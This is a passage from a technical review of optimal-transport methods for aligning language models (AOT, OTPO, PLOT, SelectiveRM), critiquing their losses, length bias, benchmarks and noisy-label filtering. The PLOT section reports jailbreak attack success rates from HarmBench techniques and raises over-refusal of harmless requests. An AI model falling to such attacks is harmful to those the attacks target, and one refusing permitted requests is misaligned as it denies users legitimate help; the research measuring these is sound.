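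Only KTO and AOT could train on this data. On HelpSteer, their averages over the six tests were almost equal (62.6 for KTO and 62.8 for AOT). On BeaverTails, AOT averaged 65.0 and KTO 62.8. The whole difference came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where AOT scored 56.3 and KTO 43.5. Melnyk and colleagues give no AlpacaEval results for these models, so it is unclear whether models trained with AOT write better answers than those trained with KTO when pairs are unavailable.

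### Batch size and β

Melnyk and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores rose as they increased the number of samples on each GPU, up to the 35 that fitted in memory. They attribute the rise to their theorem on sample size, but that theorem concerns the amount of training data, not the batch size. The bias of small batches is a better explanation. Their plot covers only AOT, so some of the gain may come from general benefits of larger batches, which DPO might share.

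They also varied β between 0.01 and 0.5. Higher values, which keep the trained model closer to the reference model, tended to lower every method's scores. They therefore used 0.01 throughout, so the advantage over DPO doesn't come from giving AOT alone a favourable β.

### Later use

Both versions of AOT remain available in TRL, an open-source library for training language models on feedback. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* advises using larger batches on each GPU. However, the trainer requires every record to contain a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, so it doesn't suit people who only have responses that were rated separately. In the IBM industry talk *Industrial Applications of Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, Mroueh also reports that companies have used the method to train models.

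Researchers have mostly adopted the general idea without developing the sorted loss further. *ENIGMA* (2025) cites AOT as a model for its transport term, but applies that term to a network's internal representations to limit how far they drift in training. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) and *PLOT* (2026) apply transport to tokens, where a cost matrix can again reflect meaning.

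## Matching tokens instead of whole responses

APLOT and AOT match whole responses with one another across a mini-batch. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, by Meng Li, Guangda Huzhang and colleagues, introduces OTPO, which matches tokens within a single preference pair. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. OTPO matches those of the chosen response with those of the rejected one and uses the transport plan to set how much each token counts in the DPO loss.

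### From tokens to pairs of tokens

A language model produces a response one token at a time, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Let q be the log-ratio of a single token between the trained and reference models, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Before multiplication by β, DPO's reward gap is

Δ = Σᵢ qᵢ⁺ − Σⱼ qⱼ⁻

where i runs over the tokens of the chosen response and j over those of the rejected one. Every token counts once. OTPO gives each token its own weight ω, so that

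Δ = Σᵢ ωᵢ⁺ qᵢ⁺ − Σⱼ ωⱼ⁻ qⱼ⁻

and then writes the same quantity as a sum over all pairs of tokens:

Δ = Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ ( qᵢ⁺ − qⱼ⁻ )

Multiplying this out shows that each chosen token's weight is the sum of its row in T, and each rejected token's weight is the sum of its column. The row sums and column sums have the same total, so the two responses must have equal total weight. DPO instead gives every token a weight of 1, so a chosen response with 20 tokens and a rejected one with 29 have total weights of 20 and 29.

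### Length bias

DPO adds up the log-ratios of a response's tokens, so the total depends on length. If every token has a log-ratio of 0.05, a 200-token response totals 10 and a 100-token response totals 5. When the chosen response is longer, the model can widen the gap by making every token slightly more likely, without learning what made that response better. Models trained this way may learn to write longer answers, a tendency called length bias.

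The earlier methods SimPO, SamPO and LDDPO reduce the difference in total weight, and all three fit OTPO's weighting formula. The last two columns of the table give the totals for a 20-token and a 29-token response.

| Method | Weight of a token | Total, 20 tokens | Total, 29 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 20 | 29 |
| SimPO | 1 divided by the response's length | 1 | 1 |
| SamPO | 1 for a random sample as large as the shorter response, 0 for the rest | 20 | 20 |
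| LDDPO (α = 0.5) | 1 up to the shorter response's length, then α | 20 | 24.5 |
| OTPO | Row or column sum of the transport plan, rescaled | 20 | 20 |

SimPO only partly fits the formula. It has no reference model, so its q is a plain log-probability, and it subtracts a fixed margin from the gap.

The OTPO paper attributes length bias to chosen responses usually being longer than rejected ones, but its own training data don't support this. In all four datasets that the researchers generated for their main experiments, the chosen response was usually shorter, with a median difference of 11 to 30 tokens. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one of those datasets still made its answers longer. Some pairs differ in length by thousands of tokens, and a few of these may have more influence than the typical pair. Equalising the totals is still a sensible precaution, because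 it stops length from affecting the gap in either direction.

### The cost matrix and the token weights

The cost of matching two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their vectors in the model's last layer:

Cᵢⱼ = ‖ hᵢ⁺ − hⱼ⁻ ‖

These vectors depend on the surrounding text, so the same word can have different vectors in two responses. The researchers considered using the difference between log-ratios as the cost but rejected it because it isn't a distance. Optimal transport doesn't require the cost to be a distance, and AOT works well with a cost that isn't one. A better reason for their choice is that they want tokens to match by meaning.

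OTPO then solves an unbalanced transport problem, which lets tokens gain or lose weight at a penalty. Every token starts with DPO's weight of 1, and the plan minimises

Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε · H(T) + τ · KL( row sums ‖ 1 ) + τ · KL( column sums ‖ 1 )

The researchers set τ to 0.2 throughout, and ε to 1 for two of their three datasets and 0.1 for the third.

In the simplest case, each response has one token, and the two tokens are a distance d apart. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weight of exp( −(d + ε) / (ε + 2τ) ). With ε = 1 and τ = 0.2, the weight is 0.49 at distance 0, 0.24 at distance 1 and 0.12 at distance 2. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response therefore keep more weight than tokens without one. This is the reverse of APLOT, where similarity raises the cost.

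Even two identical tokens lose half their weight in this example, because the entropy term also affects the total. OTPO corrects this by rescaling each response's weights to add up to the number of tokens in the shorter response. The plan then determines only how each response divides this fixed total among its tokens. The weighted gap replaces the ordinary one in the DPO loss, and the researchers' gradient formula treats the weights as constants.

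### The capital of France

The OTPO paper illustrates the weights with two answers to a question about the capital of France. The chosen response gives Paris in a full sentence and adds that the city is known for its art, culture and history. The rejected response reads "France's big city? That's Paris, I guess" and then lists writers, starting with Victor Hugo. The table shows some of the weights.

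| Chosen response | Weight | Rejected response | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.48 | Paris | 1.13 |
| Comma after "Paris" | 1.28 | Comma after "Paris" | 1.08 |
| Paris | 1.24 | France | 0.78 |
| history | 1.01 | guess | 0.70 |
| capital | 0.99 | I | 0.67 |
| art | 0.84 | Victor | 0.61 |

The method partly does what its designers want. "Paris" has a high weight in both responses, and the names of the writers have low ones. But the highest weight of all belongs to "The", a comma outweighs "Paris", and "capital" weighs slightly less than "history". Similar vectors evidently reflect grammar and position as well as relevance to the question. (The printed weights also add up to about 20 for the chosen response and 22 for the rejected one, although the rescaling should make the totals equal.)

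The words "I guess" are more of a problem for OTPO. Both responses name the right city, so a reader who prefers the first probably dislikes the second's offhand tone or its list of writers, which are the parts OTPO weights least.

### Whether shared tokens matter most

The researchers argue that because an answer can be phrased in many ways, the content two responses share is probably the part that addresses the question. They compare this to majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and its most common answer is selected. They expect the argument to hold best when the same model wrote both responses.

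Majority voting is a way to find the right answer, but preference learning is meant to find out why one response beat the other. Content that appears in both responses can't explain that. Two responses are also too few for a meaningful majority.

A single differing word can determine which response is preferred. The instructions for OTPO's human evaluation include an example in which "Paris" and "Berlin" are answers to a question about the capital of France. When each answer is a single token, rescaling sets both weights to 1, so OTPO is identical to DPO. The difficulty arises when the two words end otherwise identical sentences, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin".

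The first five words follow the same text in both sentences, so their log-ratios are the same and cancel from the gap, leaving only the last word for the model to learn from. Suppose that each word is one token, that the plan matches each token only with its counterpart, and that the vectors for "Paris" and "Berlin" are a distance of 1 apart. With ε = 1 and τ = 0.2, the shared words get a weight of 1.09 each and the last word gets 0.54. At a distance of 2, the last word gets 0.27. OTPO has moved weight from the last word to words that cancel out, so the model learns about half as much from this pair as it would with DPO, or about a quarter as much at a distance of 2.

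The real loss may be smaller. A model uses its last-layer vector to predict the next token, and the same full stop would probably follow either city, so the two vectors could be close together. Such pairs are also difficult for DPO. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses responses that differ only in their last token and finds that a long shared beginning makes the probabilities of both responses more likely to rise or fall together. Putting extra weight on the shared beginning wouldn't help, because the shared tokens cancel from the loss.

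OTPO's premise is more plausible for ordinary data, where two responses differ in dozens of places and most of the differences are incidental. Training on all of them equally could teach a model to avoid facts about Victor Hugo. Shared words also don't cancel when different text precedes them, so the model can still learn from how each response leads up to the answer. But a response may lose because of a single invented fact or dangerous instruction with no counterpart in the other response, and OTPO would give that part low weight.

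As evidence for the premise, the OTPO paper compares OTPO's weights with the behaviour of ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled much of the training data. The researchers replaced one token at a time with padding and measured how far the score fell. The drops had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights. This shows that shared tokens help a response score well on its own, but not that they explain a preference between two responses. Removing "Paris" would lower the scores of both answers about France, so the drop explains little about why one is better.

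*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach. It prompts a model to name the better response, then weights each token by how much the model attends to it while giving its verdict. The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and the first part of "doesn't", and a single one of these words can reverse the meaning of an answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what drives a verdict, but these weights don't depend on whether the other response contains a similar word.

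Other methods use the model's probabilities to identify important tokens. *TokenRatio* (2026) describes one of them, TIS-DPO, which estimates a token's weight from the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting language models give it. *PORT* (2026) objects that this requires an additional model, and instead estimates the relative quality of tokens from the distribution of the model's raw outputs across a batch. Some methods train on only a few key tokens, according to the survey of the field in *TD-DPO* (2026).

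### OTPO on AlpacaEval 2

For the main experiments, the OTPO researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 and sampled several responses to each from the model they were about to train. They scored the responses with ArmoRM and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the chosen and rejected responses. They tuned β for DPO and used the same value for OTPO, so the choice of β doesn't favour OTPO.

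The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of the benchmark used for AOT, and the judge here was GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 |
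| DPO | 48.1 | 51.5 | 2,168 |
| SimPO | 47.6 | 40.7 | 1,756 |
| SamPO | 52.2 | 46.3 | 1,806 |
| LDDPO | 52.1 | 51.7 | 2,036 |
| OTPO | 53.4 | 47.6 | 1,791 |

OTPO trails DPO by 3.9 points before the correction for length and leads it by 5.2 points after. The two measures differ because OTPO's answers are 17 percent shorter. The corrected figure is more reliable if the judge rewards padding, but some of DPO's extra length may have been useful to readers.

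Like OTPO, SamPO gives the two responses equal total weight, but it picks the tokens at random. It gains 4.0 points over DPO, compared with OTPO's 5.2, so most of OTPO's advantage in this setting could come from the equal total weight.

Elsewhere the gains are smaller. The next table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Model and source of prompts | DPO | Best other baseline | OTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
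| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HelpSteer2 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HelpSteer2 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |

OTPO comes first every time, which is better evidence than any single lead. The researchers mark every lead as significant at the 99 percent level, but that is hard to believe for the third row, where a lead of 0.2 points on 805 questions amounts to fewer than two answers. In a wider comparison on Llama-3-8B and HelpSteer2, AOT scored 28.6, about a point below OTPO.

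The largest gain in win rate came with lower scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The Llama-3-8B model averaged 66.7 on these tests before training on UltraFeedback prompts, 65.7 after DPO and 63.9 after OTPO. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.6 to 70.5. SamPO caused the same fall without using similarity, so the low weight on deciding tokens, such as the final number in a solution, may not be the cause. Training on HelpSteer2 prompts caused no such loss.

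Huang and colleagues later ran OTPO as a baseline for their own method, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.2 points above DPO's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1.4 points above it on a version of Llama 3 with less prior training. Results on other measures were mixed. On the second model, OTPO scored 7.8 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts, but its raw win rate was 3.3 points lower. Earlier researchers had tuned DPO's settings for these models, but not OTPO's, so the comparison may understate OTPO's potential. Still, it suggests that a gain of one or two points is more typical than one of five.

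### Summaries and human judges

The OTPO researchers also used each method to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, using existing comparisons from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries of 256 posts with the base model's. OTPO won 71.9 percent of the time, SamPO 63.3 percent, SimPO 55.5 percent, DPO 54.7 percent and LDDPO 44.4 percent.

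The 17-point lead over DPO is too large to be explained by chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 3 points. But the test's length limit might explain part of it. Any summary of more than 48 words counted as a loss, whatever its quality, which gave an advantage to methods that produce shorter text. The OTPO paper doesn't report how many summaries broke the limit, so it's unclear whether OTPO produced better summaries or just more summaries within the limit.

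In the human evaluation, two people compared each trained Llama-3-8B model with the original on the same 50 questions, with a tie counting as half a win. The OTPO paper calls the two evaluators experts, but describes them as members of the researchers' own institution with a high school level of English.

| Method | First judge (%) | Second judge (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTPO | 62 | 64 | 63 |
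| SimPO | 56 | 54 | 55 |
| LDDPO | 56 | 48 | 52 |
| DPO | 46 | 50 | 48 |
| SamPO | 48 | 46 | 47 |

Both judges put OTPO first, although their individual judgements had a correlation of only 0.37. OTPO leads DPO by seven or eight questions out of 50, and each win rate has a standard error of up to 7 points. The result agrees with the length-controlled win rates but is too small to confirm them. It is also hard to reconcile with DPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2, because the judges found that DPO did not improve on the original model, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's judgements showed a large improvement.

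### PLOT's target distribution

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) applies transport to tokens in another way. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. PLOT measures the cost of moving this distribution onto a fixed target meant to represent human preferences. It multiplies this cost by 8 and adds it to an existing pairwise loss such as DPO's.

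The researchers compute the target from token counts. For each token k, they take its share of all the text in the chosen responses and subtract its share of the rejected text. The difference dₖ is positive for tokens that are more common in chosen responses. Because some differences are negative, the researchers subtract the lowest one, d_min, from all of them and rescale the results to sum to one.

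This rescaling has a large side effect. The differences sum to zero, so for a vocabulary of n tokens the target probability works out as

pₖ = 1/n + dₖ / ( n · |d_min| )

A token that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, or that appears in neither, gets a probability of 1/n. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the lowest difference is −0.01, moving at most 0.1 percent of the target's mass would make it uniform. A model that matched this target would choose its tokens almost at random. The target is also the same for every prompt and every position in a response.

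The term can only help as a weak counterweight to the main loss. If the code follows the published formulas, the term mostly pushes the model to spread probability more evenly, and only a small part of its effect comes from the preference data. Training with a uniform target would show whether the preference data matter, but Zhu and colleagues don't report such a run.

### Costs for a whole vocabulary

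A cost matrix for 100,000 tokens has ten billion entries, too many for a transport problem at every step of training. PLOT avoids this by reducing each token's embedding to one number, its length:

Cₖₗ = | ‖eₖ‖ − ‖eₗ‖ |

Matching single numbers requires only sorting, as in AOT. PLOT sorts the tokens by embedding length and keeps running totals of the model's probabilities and the target's. At each token, it multiplies the difference between the two totals by the gap in length to the next token, then adds up the results. Suppose three tokens have lengths of 1, 2 and 4, with model probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and target probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The running totals differ by 0.4 after the first token and by 0.2 after the second, so the transport distance is 0.4 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 0.8. In the researchers' timing test, PLOT increased DPO's training time by less than 3 percent.

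Zhu and colleagues say that the cost captures semantic relations between tokens. However, it depends only on the lengths of the embeddings, and most of the information about meaning is in their directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but the cost of moving mass between them is zero because both have length 5. Two synonyms with embeddings of different lengths would have a higher matching cost than two unrelated words with embeddings of equal length.

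### What the PLOT experiments found

The main experiments tested resistance to harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues trained three models with three to eight billion parameters on 4,000 examples about harmlessness, using four methods with and without PLOT. They then attacked the models with six techniques from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests. For three of the techniques, the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first uses prompts that another model wrote, the second refines such prompts over many rounds, and the third adds an optimised string of characters to the request.

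| Training | Written prompts | Refined prompts | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 25.8 | 30.1 |
| DPO with PLOT | 4.4 | 16.9 | 26.8 |
| AOT | 5.8 | 21.1 | 28.9 |
| AOT with PLOT | 4.0 | 18.6 | 25.5 |

PLOT lowered the attack success rate in all 72 combinations of model, training method and attack. Each figure is an average of three runs, and most of the differences are larger than the variation between runs, so the effect appears to be real. In most cases, though, the underlying training method reduced the success rate more than PLOT did.

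Further tests on the same model suggest that the transport cost isn't the main reason for PLOT's improvement over DPO. When the researchers replaced the costs based on embedding lengths with a single cost for moving mass between any two different tokens, PLOT kept at least 86 percent of the improvement on five of the six attacks and about half on the sixth. Equal costs make token matching unnecessary, because the total cost is then half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

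Jensen-Shannon divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions, achieved about 65 percent of PLOT's improvement on written prompts and 40 percent on optimised strings. The Kullback-Leibler divergence failed because it produced infinite values, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to vocabulary size. A simpler explanation is that subtracting the lowest difference gives at least one token a target probability of exactly zero, which makes the divergence from the model to the target infinite. Adding a tiny constant to every entry would prevent this.

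The preference counts themselves contain useful information. An earlier method, DEFT, uses them with no transport and no even background. It multiplies each token's difference dₖ by the log of its probability and adds up the results. DEFT lowered the success rate on written prompts from 8.5 to 5.7 percent, compared with 4.4 for PLOT. PLOT was also less sensitive to the weight of the added loss. In a smaller test, its success rate stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 percent when that weight was changed by up to half in either direction, while DEFT's ranged from 5.2 to 6.5.

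For preferences other than safety, the researchers tested only the three-billion-parameter model with DPO. PLOT raised the average helpfulness rating that GPT-4 gave the model's responses from 7.9 to 8.7 out of 10 on 150 prompts. It also raised accuracy on 1,000 GSM8K problems from 67.5 to 68.4 percent, a gain smaller than the sampling error.

A safety-trained model can also resist attacks by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. The researchers found that models trained with PLOT used phrases such as "I'm sorry" more often when answering harmful requests. Because PLOT's target ignores the prompt, it could encourage the same phrases in reply to harmless questions. The researchers didn't directly measure refusals of harmless requests. On AlpacaEval 2, whose questions are mostly harmless, the length-controlled win rate fell from 17.9 to 13.6 percent with DPO alone and to 14.1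 percent with DPO and PLOT together. If PLOT had caused many unnecessary refusals, the win rate would probably have been lower than with DPO alone.

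## Leaving suspect labels unmatched

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (listed on the ICML 2026 website as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Feedback*) introduces SelectiveRM, which uses transport to decide which training labels to ignore. Each training example is a single response to a prompt, with a label such as "helpful" or "unhelpful", whereas APLOT, AOT and OTPO use chosen and rejected responses. SelectiveRM matches the labels with a reward model's predictions, using partial transport to leave a set share of the labels unmatched. The reward model doesn't train on the unmatched labels.

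Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that labels for single responses are often easier to collect in real products than comparisons. Labels that share a common scale also determine the prompt-dependent constant, so matching examples from different prompts is easier to justify in CleanRM than in APLOT.

### Label noise

Let r be the label an annotator gave, either 0 or 1, and let r\* be the label that reflects the true preference. Label noise means that r sometimes differs from r\*. The simplest models of noise are class-dependent, so every good response has the same chance of being labelled bad. With instance-dependent label noise, the chance of an error varies from one response to another:

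ρ(x) = P( r ≠ r\* | x )

Annotators rarely misjudge an answer that ignores the question, but they may well miss one false step in a long proof. The SelectiveRM paper argues that preference data contain this kind of noise, which it attributes to tired annotators, careless crowd workers and language-model judges that favour long but false answers.

Ordinary training minimises a pointwise loss between each prediction r̂ and its observed label. Averaged over possible labels, the loss for one response is

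(1 − ρ(x)) · ℓ( r̂, r\* ) + ρ(x) · ℓ( r̂, 1 − r\* )

With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best prediction gives the true label a probability of 1 − ρ(x). If annotators mislabel a kind of response 20 percent of the time, the model should learn a probability of 0.8 for the right label. If they mislabel it 60 percent of the time, the model learns 0.4 and picks the wrong label.

Real datasets usually have only one label for each response, and a flexible network can memorise it. A wrong label, like a mislabelled pair, affects training most when it contradicts a confident prediction. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) warn in *Two Minds Better Than One* that reward models trained on noisy preferences can overfit to the errors or learn spurious correlations.

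Randomly flipped labels mostly make a reward model less confident. They change its ranking of responses much less, as long as most labels for each kind of response are right. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models were fairly robust to flipped labels in pairwise data, although their probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting a quarter of the labels at random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3 to 80.4 percent.

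### Estimates for public datasets

The SelectiveRM researchers estimated the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags examples whose labels look wrong.

| Dataset | Annotators | Examples | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4 |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0 |
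| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8 |

Nobody checked the flagged labels, so these figures are not measured error rates. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) developed the method behind Cleanlab, which assumes that noise is class-dependent. SelectiveRM is meant to avoid that assumption.

The two highest estimates are especially doubtful. If 47.8 percent of a set of yes-or-no labels were wrong, the labels would be little better than coin flips, yet *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists both SHP and HH-RLHF among the data for training reward models. Both datasets record which of two responses people preferred. If the researchers turned these comparisons into a separate label for each response, a good answer that lost to a better one would be labelled bad, and Cleanlab could flag that label even though the annotator made no mistake.

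### Matching labels with predictions

For a batch of N examples, the cost of matching the label of example i with the model's prediction for example j is

Cᵢⱼ = ‖ zᵢ − zⱼ ‖² + ℓ( rᵢ, r̂ⱼ )

Here zᵢ is a frozen language model's embedding of a prompt and response, so it doesn't change during training. The loss ℓ is binary cross-entropy. A match has a low cost when the two responses are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. In APLOT, by contrast, similarity raises the cost.

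Suppose A and B are two similar good answers and C is a bad one. The squared distance is 0.1 between A and B, and 4 between C and each of the others. The model predicts 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C. An annotator has wrongly labelled B as bad.

| Label | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Prediction for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 6.30 |
| B: 0 (wrong) | 2.40 | 1.61 | 4.11 |
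| C: 0 | 6.30 | 5.61 | 0.11 |

B's label has no low-cost match because the predictions for B and for the similar answer A both contradict it, and the only prediction that agrees with it is for a distant response.

In the full-transport version, every label must send out a mass of 1/N and every prediction must receive the same amount. One permitted plan matches each label with its own prediction. Since the distance from an example to itself is zero, this plan costs

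(1/N) Σᵢ ( 0 + ℓ( rᵢ, r̂ᵢ ) )

which is exactly the pointwise loss. As with AOT's sorted and pairwise losses, the minimum can't exceed the cost of a permitted plan, so full transport never costs more than the pointwise loss. In the example the two are equal, at 0.61, and B's wrong label accounts for 88 percent of the total.

Full transport costs less when exchanging labels between two responses pays off. Let s be the model's score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. If response i has label 1 and response j has label 0, exchanging their labels changes the total by

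2 · ‖ zᵢ − zⱼ ‖² − ( sⱼ − sᵢ )

This can repair errors. A good response with a score of 2 and a wrong label of 0 can exchange labels with a bad response that has a score of −1 and a wrong label of 1, if the squared distance between them is below 1.5. But exchanges never change the number of positive labels, so if annotators wrongly reject some good responses and never wrongly accept bad ones, there are too few positive labels for all the good responses.

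This version needs the embedding distance because, without it, full transport would give the positive labels to the highest-scoring responses, regardless of which responses originally had them. The only information the plan would use from the labels is the number of positives in the batch, and training would reinforce the model's existing ranking.

### The quota and the training loop

SelectiveRM's final version uses partial transport, which moves only a fraction k of the mass. The researchers call k the mass quota. With k = ⅔ in the example, the best plan matches A and C with their own predictions and leaves B out, for a transport cost of 0.07.

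One training update works as follows.

1. Look up the frozen embeddings of the examples in the batch.
2. Compute the reward model's prediction for each example.
3. Fill in the cost matrix.
4. Find the lowest-cost plan T that moves a total mass of k.
5. Add up Tᵢⱼ · ℓ( rᵢ, r̂ⱼ ) over all matches and update the reward model to reduce this sum.

The distances affect which matches the plan selects, but they contribute nothing to the gradient because the embeddings are frozen. The selection can change with each update, so an example that the plan leaves out early in training may be matched again later.

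### When the filter becomes a loss threshold

Suppose the squared distance between any two different examples is larger than the highest loss that any example has on its own prediction. Matching a label with another example's prediction then always has a higher transport cost than matching any label with its own. The constraints always allow these cross-matches to be replaced with the same number of own-prediction matches, which lowers the total cost. The best plan therefore matches labels only with their own predictions.

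When kN is a whole number, partial transport reduces to a much simpler procedure. It sorts the examples by loss, matches the kN with the lowest losses, and drops the rest.

Whether this happens depends on the scale of the embeddings. The frozen model in the main experiments belongs to the Llama 3 family, whose eight-billion-parameter version produces vectors with 4,096 entries. If two such vectors differ by 0.1 in every entry, their squared distance is about 41, while the cross-entropy loss is only 4.6 when the reward model gives the observed label a probability of 1 percent. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues rescale both parts of a similar cost within each batch, but the SelectiveRM paper describes no rescaling. If the code uses the raw embeddings, SelectiveRM may act much like a loss threshold for most examples.

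### The risk bounds

The SelectiveRM researchers prove a bound for each version of the method. For full transport,

average loss against the true labels ≤ W + ρ̄ · M

where W is the transport cost, ρ̄ is the average noise rate and M is the largest possible loss. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The loss is symmetric, never exceeds M and satisfies the triangle inequality.
- When two embeddings are a distance d apart, the true preferences differ by at most L · d, and so do the model's predictions.

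For any match between label i and prediction j, the triangle inequality gives

ℓ( r̂ᵢ, rᵢ\* ) ≤ ℓ( r̂ᵢ, r̂ⱼ ) + ℓ( r̂ⱼ, rᵢ ) + ℓ( rᵢ, rᵢ\* )

On the right, smoothness limits ℓ( r̂ᵢ, r̂ⱼ ) to L times the distance between the embeddings. The next term is the label part of the transport cost, and ℓ( rᵢ, rᵢ\* ) is zero unless the label is wrong. Weighting by the transport plan and summing gives the bound.

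In practice, the method doesn't meet these conditions, because it uses cross-entropy, which is neither symmetric nor bounded. The proof also uses L times the unsquared distance in the cost, while training uses the squared distance without L. Even under the proof's conditions, a tighter bound doesn't mean a better model, because a given model's true loss is the same whichever bound is used. The pointwise loss satisfies the same inequality, and W gives a tighter bound only because it is never larger than the pointwise loss.

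For partial transport, the bound covers only the examples that the plan selects:

loss of the selected examples against their true labels ≤ Wₖ + loss due to wrong labels among the selected examples

Here Wₖ is the cost of the partial plan, and each example's weight is the mass it sends. The researchers argue that the loss due to wrong labels is much smaller than for the full dataset, because wrong labels have high costs. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The weights add up to k instead of 1, so leaving out a random 20 percent of the examples would also reduce the wrong-label term by 20 percent on average.

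A reward model has to score every kind of response, including those the plan left out. The loss on these can be as high as (1 − k) · M. If the filter removes all the wrong labels and no others, 1 − k equals ρ̄. The bound for the whole dataset then becomes Wₖ + ρ̄ · M, with the same noise term as before. Partial transport improves this bound only to the extent that Wₖ is lower than W.

### Tests with injected noise

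For the main experiments, the researchers used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the datasets with the lowest estimated noise. They converted the ratings for helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm into binary values, which they treated as the true labels. They then flipped 20 percent of the labels in each direction in the training and validation data and left the test data unchanged. All methods trained the same small three-layer network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The table gives the mean squared error on the test data.

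| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-Teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-Teaching trains two networks and treats examples with low losses as clean. ILDE, the strongest competitor to SelectiveRM, smooths the labels. SelectiveRM reduces the error of ordinary training by 36 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF, but its lead over ILDE is 8 percent there and only 1 percent on UltraFeedback. The researchers don't report variation between runs, so the smallest leads could be due to chance.

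Much of the gain over ordinary training may come from correcting a predictable shift in the model's scores. If 20 percent of labels are flipped in each direction, a model that learns the noisy label frequencies gives a certainly good response 0.8 and a certainly bad one 0.2. This adds 0.04 to the squared error even when the model separates good from bad perfectly.

The published errors provide a way to check whether this happened. Let c be the model's squared error after undoing the shift. If its predictions match the noisy frequencies, its reported squared error should be 0.04 + 0.84c and its mean absolute error should be 0.2 + 1.2c. Solving for c from the reported squared error gives a predicted absolute error to compare with the reported one.

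| Dataset | Predicted absolute error | Reported absolute error | Squared error after undoing the shift | SelectiveRM's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.095 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.270 | 0.273 | 0.058 | 0.057 |

The predicted and reported absolute errors agree to within 0.003 on all three datasets, so the ordinary model had probably learned the noisy frequencies almost exactly and memorised few individual labelling errors. If so, subtracting 0.2 from each of its predictions and dividing the result by 0.6 would make it perform about as well as SelectiveRM on PKU-SafeRLHF and better on the other two datasets.

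This correction requires the flip rates, but SelectiveRM's quota also depends on the amount of noise. Estimating the rates can give poor results, and F-correction, which builds estimated rates into the loss, reached only 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The correction also assumes that every response's label is equally likely to be flipped.

SelectiveRM has the opposite fault on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its predictions are closer to 0 and 1 than their accuracy justifies. Its mean absolute error is 0.074, only 1.3 times its mean squared error, whereas the ratio for well-calibrated probabilities is 2. A filter that removes disagreeing labels would have this effect, because the remaining labels are nearly unanimous.

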